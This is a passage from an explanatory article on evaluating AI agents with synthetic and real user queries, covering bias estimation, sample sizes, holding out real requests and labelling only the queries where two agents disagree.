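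If the bias is measured as the gap between an agent's synthetic and real scores, subtracting it from the synthetic score just gives the real score again. For example, an agent that scores 75% on the synthetic set and 60% on 40 real queries has a measured bias of 15 points, so its corrected score is 75 − 15 = 60%. The synthetic set adds information only when combined with something else, such as paired queries, known proportions of each query type, or a gap that earlier agents share.

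Checking whether two agents have the same bias takes no fewer real queries than measuring the gap between the agents directly. If they differ on 20% of real queries, measuring either the difference between their biases or the gap between the agents to within 5 points takes about 310 real queries.

A small set of real queries can be enough to detect a large bias. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real queries before launch. At a success rate near 50%, 50 queries give an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 20 points, and 100 queries give the same chance of detecting a bias of 14 points. Either sample size would easily have been enough to detect the bias of about 30 points or more in their study, but a bias of 10 points could have been missed.

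Comparing the queries themselves takes less data and doesn't require running the agent. In the Warsaw study, generated questions were so much longer than students' questions that a few dozen of each would have shown the difference. Rare types of request are harder to find. A type that makes up 5% of real requests has an 8% chance of being absent from a sample of 50, and a type that makes up 2% has a 36% chance.

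### Dividing the work between the two sets

A generator that starts from real requests is more likely to reproduce their length, vagueness and mix of topics. Wang and colleagues had a model write new T1 conversations from five real examples at a time. The new conversations covered 71% of the range of real outputs when the examples changed each time, and 52% when they stayed the same. But variants of one request resemble each other, as queries from one template do, so they provide less information than the same number of independent queries.

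Real requests used as seeds for synthetic queries should not reappear in the final test, because developers will have tuned the agent on close copies of them. A team with 120 real requests might use 40 as seeds and keep the other 80 unseen until it has to choose between finished versions. Until then, it can use the synthetic queries for routine checks, such as whether an update has broken a rarely used tool.

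Making the final choice on real queries can keep a team from adopting a needlessly slow system. In the Warsaw study, the search system that scored best on generated questions took 2.70 seconds per question, eight times as long as the fastest one. On students' questions, the two systems found the right page equally often.

Reporting the scores on real and synthetic queries separately is more informative than averaging them. For example, an evaluator could report the pass rates of ChinaTravel's planner on human and synthetic requests, each with its own confidence interval. Readers can then see the gap and judge which set is closer to their own use. If the synthetic score rises from version to version while the real one stays the same, the developers may be fitting the agent to the query generator.

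When the aim is to compare two agents, labels are worth most on queries where the agents did different things. Suppose both agents attempt 1,000 unlabelled real requests, and a program finds that they left the database in the same state on 700 of them. If the score depends only on that state, the agents must have the same score on those 700, whatever the right answer is. The evaluator can draw 50 of the other 300 at random, have people label them, and calculate

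A's lead = 0.3 × A's average lead on the labelled queries

If the agents' scores differ on 20% of all 1,000 requests and the true gap is 5 points, labelling 50 of the 300 requests on which the agents disagree estimates the gap with a standard error of about 3.4 points. Labelling 50 of the 1,000 at random would give a standard error of 6.3 points, and reaching 3.4 would take about 170 labels. The 50 labels from the 300 don't show either agent's overall success rate, because requests on which the agents disagree are probably harder than average. Those 50 also have to be chosen at random, since picking the most striking disagreements would bias the result.
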